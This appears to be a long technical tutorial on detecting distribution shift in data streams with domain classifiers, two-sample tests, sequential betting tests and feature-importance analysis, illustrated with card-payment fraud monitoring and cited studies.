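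Leave-one-out testing adds the problem described earlier, that removing a Monday record leaves the training set with a slightly higher share of Sunday records. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured the effect on random data, where an unbiased test would give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours averaged 0.48, because their predictions depended less on the balance of the training set.

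The solution is to keep the class balance the same in every training set. When Austin and colleagues used classes of equal size and left out one record from each at a time, the average AUC returned to 0.50. Their more general method leaves out one record for testing and drops a random record of the opposite class from training. On 49 real datasets, it raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

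A cross-validated accuracy of 0.40 therefore does not justify reversing the classifier's guesses and reporting 0.60. The analyst should check that the folds are balanced, and find the range of scores expected by chance by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure.

### Fixing the counts

The simplest way to make scores comparable is to use the same numbers of training and held-out records for every pair of days. Equal training counts stop busy days from scoring higher just because their classifiers had more data to learn from, and equal held-out counts give the scores similar noise. The scores will still be too low, especially for faint differences, so their order is more reliable than their ratios.

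Cutting every day to the size of the smallest keeps the counts fixed, but one very short day can make all the scores much less reliable. Suppose 91 days have 25,000 payments each, and a network fault leaves the 92nd with 500. Cutting every day to 500 leaves 400 training and 100 held-out payments per day. In the earlier example with 50 features, the expected score for two full days would fall from 0.196 to 0.140, and the standard deviation from held-out sampling would rise from 0.01 to 0.07. With that much noise, the highest of 4,186 scores between identical days would be about 0.25. The cut would make the 4,095 comparisons between full days less reliable in order to match their counts to the 91 comparisons that involve the short day.

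It is better to build the main matrix from the 91 full days and compare the short day with each of them separately, using 400 training payments per day. To interpret these scores, the analyst also needs scores for some pairs of full days with the same training count. The classifiers for those pairs can still be tested on 5,000 held-out payments from each day.

Plotting the score against the number of training records shows how much that number matters. The analyst might train on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 20,000 payments per day, always scoring the same held-out set. If the curve is still rising at the end, the score depends heavily on the number of records, and the analyst should report both. If the curve has levelled off, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help this classifier, although another might do better. Some curves level off very early. Flint and colleagues saw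 no improvement beyond 30 training scans, even with 58,255 features, and suggest that the classifier was learning a simple rule.

The curves for two pairs of days can also cross. A forest may need relatively few payments to detect a small change in the average amount in one pair, but thousands to detect a larger change in the relationship between amount and merchant type in the other. The first pair would then look further apart with a small training set and the second with a large one, so the order of the pairs at any single count is not a reliable guide to their true order.

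### Repeated draws and confidence intervals

Even with fixed counts, a second draw of payments from the same days will give a different score. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* splits the variance of the accuracy into two parts:

variance of accuracy = average variance from the held-out records + variance of the classifier's true accuracy

The first part is at most 1/(4*N*) with *N* held-out records, so it shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. The second part arises because a different training sample or random start produces a better or worse classifier, and more held-out records don't reduce it.

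An ordinary confidence interval covers only the first part. For small held-out sets, the Wilson interval is more accurate than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors:

( *aN* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*N* + *z*²/4) ) / (*N* + *z*²)

where *a* is the accuracy and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 14 of 20 guesses are right, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85.

The road-test researchers look for the source of a difference only if the lower end of a Wilson interval for the classifier's accuracy is at least 0.51. This rule accounts for both significance and size. With their roughly 20,000 held-out records, a one-sided 95% bound would require a measured accuracy of about 0.516. A larger held-out set would bring the required accuracy closer to 0.51 but never below it, so more records alone cannot make a trivial difference qualify.

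To capture both parts of the variance, the analyst should repeatedly draw new samples from both days, train a new classifier, and score it, then report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A day with 300,000 payments can supply 12 separate samples of 25,000. If the draws share no payments and cardholders rarely appear in more than one, the spread of the scores is a fair guide to how much a single score can vary.

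Days with few records do not allow this, and splitting the same records repeatedly is a poor substitute. The training sets overlap, so the scores vary less than scores from new data would. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* applied a t-test to fold scores from pure noise. The test gave false alarms more than 5% of the time even with a single round of cross-validation, and the rate rose with each repetition, because repetitions shrank the estimated standard error without adding any data.

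### Comparing a day with itself

The same-day baseline described earlier, which compares two samples from one day, shows what scores the procedure produces when the distribution has not changed. Each sample should be as large as those in the real comparisons, and all of a cardholder's payments should go into the same sample. Repeating this for many days gives a range of scores to compare with the real ones. If 95% of the baseline scores are below 0.02, a score of 0.03 between two days is probably more than noise.

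The analyst cannot tell from the baseline whether the classifier had enough training records. With samples of 50 records, Bischoff and colleagues found that accuracy was close to 0.5 whether the two samples came from the same distribution or from different ones. The analyst can check for this by planting a known difference, for example by replacing 10% of one sample with contactless payments from the same day that are in neither sample. They can then use the day's share of contactless payments to calculate the resulting distance. If the classifier still scores at chance, a low score between two real days is no evidence that they are alike.

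## Watching a stream of days

A team that monitors payments receives a new batch every day and has to decide whether to act. It needs a reference to compare each batch with and a threshold score that triggers an alarm. It also has to allow for the hundreds of tests it will run in a year, because some will score high by chance even if the distribution never changes.

### What to compare today with

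The obvious references are yesterday, the same weekday last week, the period from which the fraud model learned, and a moving window such as the last 28 days. To see how they differ, suppose the only feature is whether a payment is contactless. The total variation distance between two days is then the difference between their contactless shares. Take three patterns, one at a time:

- **Weekly cycle:** the share is 50% from Monday to Saturday and 35% on Sunday.
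- **Slow trend:** the share rises by 0.1 percentage points every day.
- **Sudden break:** the share jumps from 50% to 60% one Wednesday and stays there.

With unlimited data and the best possible classifier, the distances would be:

| Reference | Weekly cycle | Slow trend | Sudden break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 0.15 on Sundays and Mondays, otherwise 0 | 0.001 every day | 0.10 on the first day, then 0 |
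| Same weekday last week | 0 every day | 0.007 every day | 0.10 for seven days, then 0 |
| Fixed 28-day training period | 0.13 on Sundays, 0.02 on other days | 0.015 at first, growing by 0.001 a day | 0.10 from then on |
| Moving 28-day window | 0.13 on Sundays, 0.02 on other days | 0.015 every day | 0.10 on the first day, falling to 0 over four weeks |

Comparing each day's payments with the previous day's raises an alarm twice a week for a known weekly cycle and misses the trend. The trend produces a distance of only 0.001 between consecutive days, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005 and would take more than six million held-out payments to detect reliably. Yet after 100 days the trend has changed the payments as much as the sudden break did.

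Comparing each day with the fixed training period is the best way for the owner of a fraud model to check whether today's payments still resemble the ones the model was trained on. The weekly cycle shows up in these scores, but comparing each day only with training days of the same type, such as Sundays with Sundays, removes it and leaves the trend and the break. A second comparison, with the same weekday last week, helps to date a change, because its score returns to normal a week after a sudden break.

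Public holidays need special treatment. A rule that compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier raises two alarms around Easter Monday, one on the holiday itself and one on the following Monday. Treating holidays as Sundays, as the Belgian groups suggest, avoids most of these alarms. Seasonal changes are harder to handle. If the training period covers only March, Christmas shopping will look like a break, and only data from earlier Decembers can show that it is a normal seasonal change.

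*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used both a moving and a fixed reference. In artificial data streams with three known changes each, it compared every window of 5,000 records with the 5,000 before it. For three of the four families of streams plotted, the p-value of a kernel test fell below 0.05 around every change and stayed high elsewhere. This matches the "yesterday" row of the table, where a break is visible only while the two windows lie on either side of it. For data from the online shop Trendyol, the paper switched to a fixed reference, which also needed much less computation.

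### Setting the alarm from ordinary days

With 10,000 held-out payments, a classifier's accuracy at telling two ordinary Tuesdays apart can easily exceed the single-test threshold of 0.508. A team that gets an alarm every morning will soon stop reading the alarms. A more useful null hypothesis is that today differs from its reference no more than ordinary days differ from theirs.

The team can learn what is ordinary from its own records:

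1. Choose a past period with no known faults or breaks.
2. Run the live procedure on every day in it, with the same rule for choosing the reference, the same sample sizes and the same type of classifier.
3. Group the scores by type of day.
4. Set the alarm for each type near the top of its scores.

These scores include the real variation between similar days, which a same-day baseline leaves out.

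The number of past scores limits how rare false alarms can be. If today is an ordinary day, its score is about equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so it exceeds all *n* past scores with probability about 1/(*n* + 1). A year of Tuesdays, each compared with the Tuesday before, gives 51 scores and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 52. Raising an alarm whenever a score exceeds all the past ones, with each day of the week treated separately, would produce about seven false alarms a year. Pooling Monday to Thursday, if those days behave alike, gives about 204 scores and a rate of 1 in 205. These rates are approximate because consecutive comparisons share a day.

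Pullu and colleagues set one of their thresholds this way, and a single odd batch largely determined it. They cut a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows into 50 slices, planted an artificial change in the later ones, and set the threshold of a kernel test at the 99th percentile of its values on 29 unchanged slices. One of the 29 had a value about 20 times the average. The rows in this slice really were unusual, describing collections of products 19% larger than average, while the slices on either side were within 2% of the reference on every feature.

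Pullu and colleagues kept this batch, but whether to keep one like it depends on which changes a team wants to be alerted to. Keeping it makes the monitor less sensitive to smaller changes. Without it, the monitor will raise an alarm the next time something similar happens, which may be what a fraud team wants.

The quiet period must also resemble the data that the monitor will later receive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window of scores from programs that check prompts to a language model for harmful content. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high as expected until Leong reset the threshold using representative traffic. A payment company that sets its alarm threshold in quiet February should likewise expect too many false alarms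 in December.

### Thousands of comparisons

The Belgian matrix has 4,186 pairs of days. Testing each pair at the 0.05 level would have flagged about 209 pairs as different even if all 92 days had the same distribution. Daily monitoring accumulates tests more slowly, but with one independent test a day at the same level, the probability of at least one false alarm still passes 50% after 14 days.

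The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the Belgian matrix, the level becomes 0.05 / 4,186, or about 0.000012. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 4.22 standard deviations with this probability, so with 10,000 held-out payments the accuracy threshold rises from 0.508 to 0.5 + 4.22 × 0.005, or about 0.521. The probability of any false alarm in the whole matrix is then at most 5%. The higher threshold also lowers the power to detect small differences. A single uncorrected test detects a true accuracy of 0.52 99% of the time, but the corrected test detects it only about 40% of the time.

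Comparisons that share a day are dependent, since one unusual sample can raise the scores in a whole row of the matrix. The expected number of false alarms is still 209, but they occur in clusters, and a cluster can be mistaken for a real change on one day. The Bonferroni correction remains valid because it doesn't assume independence. In monitoring, an unusual fixed reference sample can likewise raise every later score. Drawing a new sample from the reference period each day reduces the problem.

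If monitoring has no planned end, the significance level can't be divided by the total number of tests. One solution is to lower the level each day, for example to 0.05 / (*t*(*t* + 1)) on day *t*. These levels never add up to more than 0.05. The accuracy threshold then rises very slowly, from 0.510 on the first day to 0.522 on day 100 and 0.527 on day 1,000.

Leong's thresholds handle repeated testing differently. Leong ran the monitor on 50 quiet streams, recorded the highest value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This controls the chance of a false alarm over a whole stream and automatically accounts for the dependence between overlapping windows. In a check with 200 quiet streams for each of four programs, the share with a false alarm ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. A threshold at the 97th percentile should give 3%, so 50 streams were probably too few to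 estimate it well.

### Betting on the next record

All these corrections treat each day's test separately, so a small difference that persists for weeks never accumulates into strong evidence. Sequential tests combine evidence across days, and the analyst can check them as often as they like.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, describe such a test as a gambling game. For each record, a fair coin flip decides whether to draw it from today or from the reference. The analyst then bets on the answer, using the domain classifier's estimate:

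1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained classifier.
2. Take the next record and compute *g* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the classifier's estimated probability that the record is from today.
3. Stake a fraction λ of the wealth. If the record is from today, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ*g*. If it is from the reference, multiply it by 1 − λ*g*.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a test at the 0.05 level, reject the null hypothesis and stop.
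5. Otherwise, add the record to the training data, update the classifier, and choose the next λ, between 0 and 0.5, according to how well past bets have paid.

If the days have the same distribution, the features carry no information about the coin flip. The wealth is then equally likely to be multiplied by 1 + λ*g* or 1 − λ*g*, so its expected value stays the same. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth starting at 1 ever reaches 20 in such a fair game is at most 1/20. This limit applies to the whole stream, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 1/20 however often the wealth is checked.

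Suppose the days differ, and for each record the classifier gives the more likely day a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by 10% after a correct guess and falls by 10% after a wrong one. Its logarithm rises by 0.6 × ln 1.1 + 0.4 × ln 0.9 = 0.015 per record on average, so the wealth takes about 200 records to reach 20. A fixed test using a classifier with the same accuracy needs about 150 held-out records for 80% power, plus a training set. The betting test needs no held-out set, because the analyst bets on each record before training on it.

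Staking everything (λ = 1) would cut the 200 records to about 150, but is dangerous if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose it still gives probabilities of 60% but is right only 52% of the time. The wealth shrinks with λ = 1 or λ = 0.5, but grows slowly with λ = 0.2. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust the stake as they go. In their simulations, staking everything worked better when they supplied the ideal classifier, and adjusting the stake worked better when the classifier had to learn.

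They also tested the method on 802 photographs of faces with positive or negative expressions, using a small neural network. In each of 200 random orderings, both their test and a sequential kernel test eventually detected the difference, and theirs needed fewer photographs.

If the analyst draws one record from each of two streams in every round, the test also remains valid when both streams change together. When Podkopaev and Ramdas shifted both distributions by the same amount after 250 observations, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. A payment company could use this design to compare terminals running new software with terminals running the old version. If Sundays and holidays affected both groups equally, the company would not need to correct for the calendar.

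### From records to daily batches

Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, apply the same idea to batches, and a batch can be a day. Their evidence takes the form of an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For each new batch, they use a classifier trained only on earlier batches and compute

e-value = product over all records of (probability the classifier gave to the true label / that label's share of the batch)

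They multiply the e-values of successive batches and reject the null hypothesis when the product reaches 20.

Dividing by the share corrects for unequal numbers of records. Suppose 80% of a batch comes from today and 20% from the reference. A classifier that ignores the features and always gives today a probability of 0.8 gets a factor of 1 for every record, so a difference in volume alone produces no evidence. A classifier that gives a reference record a 0.3 probability of being from the reference gets a factor of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. To protect the product from an overconfident classifier, Pandeva and colleagues mix its probabilities with the shares, in the proportion that would have worked best on the previous batch.

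They compared the e-value test with three ordinary classifier tests on artificial data, facial expressions, and real and computer-generated handwritten digits. The ordinary tests had more power with the smallest samples of faces, but the e-value test was the first to reach 100% power. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout. However, the ordinary tests used only a seventh of the records for testing and five sevenths for training. An even split might have given them more power, so the comparison probably favors the e-value test.

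With batches of 16 or 32, the test detected a difference using fewer records in total, but with batches of 128 it needed only three steps on the faces. With batches of 8, the test lost power on the digits, probably because training became unstable.

On days with many records, sequential tests have the same drawback as ordinary ones because they also test for any difference, however small. If the classifier is right 51% of the time and its probabilities are accurate, a bet with λ = 0.5 reaches a wealth of 20 after about 20,000 records. At 10,000 records a day, two days that differ trivially from the reference are enough to trigger an alarm.

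The analyst can avoid this by betting only that the accuracy exceeds some tolerated level *a*. After each record, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(1 − *a*) if the guess was right and by 1 − λ*a* if it was wrong. If *a* = 0.53, the wealth grows on average only if the accuracy is above 0.53, which would mean a total variation distance above 0.06. Leong used a betting test of this general form on a stream of scores, with the average of past quiet scores as the tolerated level. Leong points out that the guarantee requires the true average, which past data can only estimate. The guarantee also assumes that the chance of a correct guess doesn't depend on earlier records, which fails if one cardholder's payments follow one another.

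### A sliding window instead of a running total

Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) designed the method in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* to detect changes that begin late, grow gradually or disappear again. They deliberately avoided a sequential test because a running total of evidence does not suit changes that come and go. Their classifier also predicts the source of each record before training on it, but they count only the correct predictions in a recent window. They report a shift if an exact binomial confidence interval for the accuracy excludes 0.5.

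A two-sample test gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms when it is repeated every day. At the 0.01 level, each check has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so a year of daily checks would produce up to three or four on average.

In one experiment, the reference consisted of photographs of 60 dog breeds, and the shift brought in 60 other breeds. The new breeds either arrived all at once in two separate spells, became steadily more common, or became more common and then faded away. The table gives the number of new images after the shift began before each method detected it in at least 80% of runs:

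| Method | Separate spells | Growing | Growing, then fading | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, every record used twice | 190 | 620 | 310 | 0.95% |
| Classifier, every second record held out | 720 | Never | Never | 0.41% |
| Kernel test with a learned kernel | 180 | 790 | Never | 3.42% |
| Betting test with a constant rule | 660 | Never | Never | 0.29% |

The first two rows differ only in how they use the records, so testing on each record before training on it accounts for the whole drop from 720 images to 190. The kernel test was slightly faster in the first column, but it exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate of 1%. The betting test used a fixed rule, so the adjustable stakes of Podkopaev and Ramdas might do better.

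Jang and colleagues also blurred or distorted ordinary photographs. When they increased the share of distorted images in steps, their method needed about 2,100 images to detect the change, while the version that held out every second record needed about 3,700 to 4,100.

A sliding window drops old records, so it can detect a fault on Friday and confirm on Monday that the fault is gone. A betting test stops at its first alarm and must then start again, but it can detect a difference that persists for months and is too faint to stand out in any single window.

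### Comparisons with other detectors

The best-known comparison of shift detectors is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). They altered images or changed how common each class was, then tried many combinations of a method for simplifying the data and a test for differences. The methods included a domain classifier, but the best results came from passing the images through a classifier already trained for another purpose and running two-sample tests on its outputs. Domain classifiers were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

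Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this study in 2026, but left out the domain classifier. Their detection rates differed from the original ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. The number of images needed to detect a change depended heavily on what fraction of them had changed. When they added random noise to every new image, running one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per pixel typically detected it with 50 images. Detection took 200 images when half of them had noise, and 10,000 when a tenth did.

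Their Trendyol experiment also had no domain classifier. The change they planted was in an artificial yes-or-no label, which they included among the 11 columns that each test compared. In the stronger version, about 26% of the labels in a fully affected slice changed. The first two rows below cover this version only, and the others also include a weaker one:

| Test | Changed slices flagged | Unchanged slices flagged | Seconds per slice |
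|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test, fast approximation | 80.4% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Kernel test, exact | 100% | 98.4% | 36.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on random projections | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

The last three tests were useless here because they flagged nearly every slice. For the column-by-column test, Pullu and colleagues blame two columns of identification numbers, whose distributions differed far more between the reference and every slice than the label's did. A domain classifier would have used the same columns, just as it would use a transaction number to recognise a day. Much of the approximate kernel test's low false-alarm rate came from setting its threshold on unchanged slices. In the weaker version, where only about 1.4% of labels changed, the test detected nothing.

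Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three free software libraries, Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, on aerial photographs from different collections. None of the methods was a domain classifier. The shift lowered one image-recognition model's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Methods that compared a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with the reference generally detected the shift more often with larger windows, though one of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, already did well with 16 images. The detection rates cover only windows that had shifted, so they don't measure how often each method would raise a false alarm.

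Methods that scored one image at a time took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUC for telling new images from familiar ones was only 0.71 to 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz also found that the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, so running times depend on the software as well as the method.

The dog-breed experiment is the most direct evidence of how a domain classifier performs against other detectors on a stream, because neither 2026 comparison included one. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate that the total computing time of their betting test with logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of records, while that of a sequential kernel test grows with the square of that number. Ten times as many payments would therefore take ten times as long with the classifier and a hundred times as long with the kernel test.

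## Finding what changed and whether it matters

A high score shows that two days differ, but not which features changed or whether a fraud model still works on the new payments. The trained domain classifier can help identify which features changed. Checking whether the model still works usually requires fraud labels, because a large change can be harmless, and the model can get worse even when the features haven't changed.

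### Reading the classifier

Training a random forest also produces a measure of each feature's importance, called Gini importance. If a fraction *p* of a group of records comes from Monday, the group's Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if all the records come from one day. Each split in a tree reduces the impurity, and this reduction, weighted by the number of records being split, is added to a total for the feature used. A feature's Gini importance is its total, averaged over the trees.

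In the shop chain example, splitting by payment size first doesn't reduce a tree's impurity, because small and large payments are both an even mix of the two days. Splitting the small payments by payment method then lowers their impurity from 0.5 to 0.451, and all of that reduction counts towards the importance of payment method. In trees that split by method first, the reduction counts towards size instead, so the two features have about equal importance over the whole forest. Their importance shows that both are involved, but not that the change is in the relationship between them.

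Some feature will have the highest importance even if both days have the same distribution, so the analyst needs a threshold for unusually high importance. The hypoRF test already trains a new forest after each shuffle of the labels. Hediger and colleagues record the largest feature importance in each shuffle and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. If the distributions are the same, the chance that any feature exceeds it is about 5%, however many features there are.

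Two examples each compare 300 records of five independent normal features with 300 records in which some or all of the features are correlated. In the first, two of the five have a correlation of 0.8. The test rejected the null hypothesis with a p-value of 0.0099, and only those two features exceeded the threshold, although no feature's own distribution had changed. In the second, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.4. The test again rejected the null hypothesis, but no feature exceeded the threshold.

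The second result arises because trees that keep splitting until their groups are nearly pure remove almost all the impurity, whether the labels are real or shuffled. The total importance is therefore nearly fixed, and a feature stands out only if its share is larger than it would be with shuffled labels. When all five features contribute equally, each gets about a fifth, the same as with shuffled labels. For the same reason, one very strong feature, such as a leaked date, can take so much of the importance that another feature that really changed falls below the threshold.

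Importance is also split between correlated features. In the breast cancer data described earlier, three of the 2,905 genes exceeded the threshold, but neighbouring genes were so similar that which ones the forest used was almost arbitrary. Hediger and colleagues are therefore more confident that chromosomes 3 and 8 matter than that these three particular genes do. They also used 94 characteristics of 501 stocks to compare months when a stock's return was above the overall median with months when it was below. The p-value was almost zero, but only one characteristic, the previous month's return, was significant.

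Another way to measure importance is to shuffle one feature's values among the held-out records and see how far the score falls. This works with any classifier, but it can make two features that carry the same information both look unimportant, because the classifier can still use one when the other is shuffled.

Retraining without a suspect feature has the same weakness, so the analyst should also remove features in groups. Suppose 2 × accuracy − 1 is 0.30 with all features, 0.28 without the amount, 0.27 without the merchant type and 0.05 without either. Each feature seems to matter little when removed alone, but together they account for most of the difference. Hediger and colleagues note that a test may still reject after the analyst has removed every significant feature, if a weaker change is spread over the remaining ones.

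The held-out records with the most extreme probabilities can show what kind of payment has appeared or disappeared. If 40 of the 50 payments that the classifier most confidently assigns to Tuesday are for exactly 20 euros at petrol stations, the analyst can check those payments for a promotion, a fault or fraud. This method works less well when only the relationships between features change. In the shop chain, even an ideal classifier gives no payment more than a 71% probability of coming from Sunday, and a small payment with a PIN looks ordinary.

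### The virtual classifier

In *Unsupervised Change Analysis Using Supervised Learning*, Hido, Idé and colleagues (2008) used the method mainly to explain how data had changed. Their example was a marketing researcher who knows that this year's customers differ from last year's and wants to know how. At around the same time, in *Change-Point Detection with Supervised Learning and Feature Selection*, Eruhimov, Martyanov and colleagues looked for when a data stream changes and which features contribute to each change.

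Hido and colleagues called their domain classifier a "virtual classifier" because it learns made-up labels. They measured its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation and compared it with the larger dataset's share of the records, using a binomial test that has the weaknesses described earlier. If the result was significant, they retrained the classifier on all the records and examined it. They mostly used a single decision tree, which a person can read from the top down, starting with the most informative features. A single tree is easier to read than a forest but less stable. If two features are almost equally informative, changing a few records can change which one appears at the top.

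In the first experiment, each dataset had 500 records and ten normally distributed features. The first feature had a standard deviation of 4 in one dataset and 1 in the other, and the second feature had the reverse. The decision tree identified which dataset a record came from 79.7% of the time, close to the best possible 84.4%, and its rules used only those two features. Logistic regression scored 50.5%, below the 52.7% needed for significance, because each feature had the same average in both datasets. When the two datasets had the same distribution, the tree scored 50.0%.

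They then took 1,813 spam emails from a public collection and compared the first half of the file with the second. The tree's accuracy was 54.8%, above the threshold of 52.0%, and its main features were the frequencies of "edu", "85" and "hp". Nobody had suggested that the emails were in a meaningful order, so the result was a useful warning to anyone who trains on the first part of such a file and tests on the rest.

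Hido and colleagues' best-known example is less convincing. They compared emails from the third and fourth quarters of 2001 at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt that December. A decision tree based on the 150 most frequent words classified 64.1% of emails correctly. They connect the word at the top of the tree, "position", with employees about to lose their jobs, and "Jeff", close below it, with Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive who had resigned in August. But the top rule applied to only 132 emails, which used "position" more than eight times each, and 121 of those came from the third quarter, before the bankruptcy. Enron was also a trading company, so "position" may have meant a market position. The classifier found words that distinguish the two quarters, but explaining why they do would have required reading the emails.

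### When a high score does no harm

Suppose a fraud model uses the amount, the merchant type and the payment method, but not the cardholder's age. The bank then issues 100,000 cards to students, who shop much as its other customers do. A domain classifier with age among its features easily tells the weeks before the cards were issued from the weeks after. But the fraud model scores payments as it did before, and if thieves steal student cards no more often than others, it catches the same share of frauds.

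*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) simulated a case like this with 8,000 records from each of two datasets. The averages of two features fell from 1 to 0 between the datasets, and the model's accuracy fell by 5.4%. Only one feature caused the accuracy drop, because the other had no effect on the target and the model did not use it. Three standard tests for changed features, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, flagged both. The paper's method, SHIFT, which looks for changes in the model's errors, flagged only the feature that caused the drop.

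Changes in features that the model does use can also be harmless. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's error rate for payments of kind *x*. If the link between features and fraud stays the same, then

change in average error = sum over all *x* of (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) × *L*(*x*)

where *P* and *Q* are the old and new distributions of the features. This change is at most the total variation distance times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. If the distance is 0.30 and the error rate is between 1% and 3% for every kind of payment, the average error can rise by at most 0.6 percentage points. It falls if the new payments are mostly of kinds that the model rates well. A trained classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance, so its score cannot strictly rule out a larger rise.

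Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found both harmful and harmless shifts in medical images. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to decide whether small patches of tissue contained a tumour. The reference data were 33,560 patches from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. They also drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half with tumours and half without, from each of two other hospitals, which each used a different scanner.

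They measured how far each batch was from the reference with MMD, the Wasserstein distance, the Mahalanobis distance (which allows for the features' spread and correlations) and the AUC of a logistic regression trained as a domain classifier. They divided each score by its average for 20 batches from the reference itself:

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance, relative to the reference | about 25 times | about 25 times |
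| Mahalanobis distance, relative to the reference | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| AUC of the domain classifier, relative to the reference | about double | about double |
| Change in the tumour model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

All four scores detected a large shift at both hospitals, but the tumour model got much worse at one and slightly better at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was larger at the hospital where the model improved. The domain classifier could hardly have ranked the two shifts, because its AUC doubled from about 0.5, which put it close to the maximum of 1.

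The measure in the last row of the table needs no labels. Guan and Zhou take the average distance of the model's estimated probabilities from 0.5 and double it, so that 0 means complete uncertainty and 1 complete confidence. The measure moved in the same direction as the AUC in every batch, but the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they amount to two examples of the pattern rather than 40. The measure would also need changes for card fraud. When only a few payments in 10,000 are frauds, nearly all the estimated probabilities are close to 0, and the average would barely move if the probabilities for the frauds moved toward 0.5.

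### When a low score is no comfort

Fraudsters made about 4 in 10,000 payments in the Belgian data. If they all switched overnight from jewellers to petrol stations, where the fraud model predicts little fraud, the model would miss nearly every fraud. If genuine payments stayed the same, the distribution of the features would change by a total variation distance of at most 0.0004. Even at that distance, the best possible domain classifier would be right only 50.02% of the time, and detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 40 million held-out payments. If genuine customers also happened to buy a little more jewellery and a little less petrol, the distribution of the features might not change at all.

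The model's confidence wouldn't reveal such a change either, because it too depends only on the features. To find the change, the team has to wait for the fraud labels and then separate any change in fraud from the change in the features.

Hido and colleagues trained one model on each period's labelled records, applied both models to all the records, and measured change as the share of records on which the two disagreed. They then trained a virtual classifier to separate those records from the rest, so that its rules described where the models differed.

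The data were 4,683 records of academic activities at a research laboratory, such as editing a journal, which an administrator had marked as important or unimportant. Two of the 13 comparisons between neighbouring quarters showed clearly more disagreement than the rest, and both coincided with a change of administrator. The other 11 showed roughly how much disagreement to expect anyway, since two models trained on different records from the same source will sometimes disagree. The virtual classifier's rules showed that one new administrator gave more weight to committee work and journal editing than the previous one had.

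### A test for the link between features and target

The classifier-based test in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* removes the change in the features by reweighting. Each record in the second sample gets the weight

*r*(*x*) = probability of *x* in the first sample's distribution / probability of *x* in the second's

After weighting, the features have the same distribution in both samples, so any remaining difference in the joint distribution of features and target comes from a change in P(*y* | *x*).

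The following invented example has 10,000 payments from each of two months:

| | Contactless | PIN |
|---|---|---|
| First month: payments (frauds) | 5,000 (50) | 5,000 (150) |
| Second month: payments (frauds) | 8,000 (80) | 2,000 (120) |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Second month, weighted: payments (frauds) | 5,000 (50) | 5,000 (300) |

The overall fraud rate is 2% in both months, so a team that watched only this rate would think nothing had happened. Weighting shows that PIN payments have become twice as risky. The overall rate didn't rise because contactless payments, which are safer, increased.

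With many features, the analyst cannot make such a table and uses a classifier instead:

1. Use half of the records to train a classifier that guesses the month from the features and the target together, with the second month's records weighted.
2. Use most of the other half to estimate the weights, and keep the rest as a test set with *m* records from each month.
3. Let *A*₁ be the fraction of the first month's test records that the classifier labels correctly. For the second month, let *A*₂ be the average of *r*(*x*) for correctly labelled records and 0 for the others.
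4. Compute *z* = √*m* × (*A*₁ + *A*₂ − 1) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁² and *s*₂² are the variances of the values averaged in step 3. Report a change at the 0.05 level if *z* is above 1.645.

If P(*y* | *x*) has not changed and the weights are right, *A*₁ + *A*₂ is 1 on average for every classifier. In general, the best classifier's sum is 1 plus the total variation distance between the first month and the weighted second month, as with ordinary accuracy.

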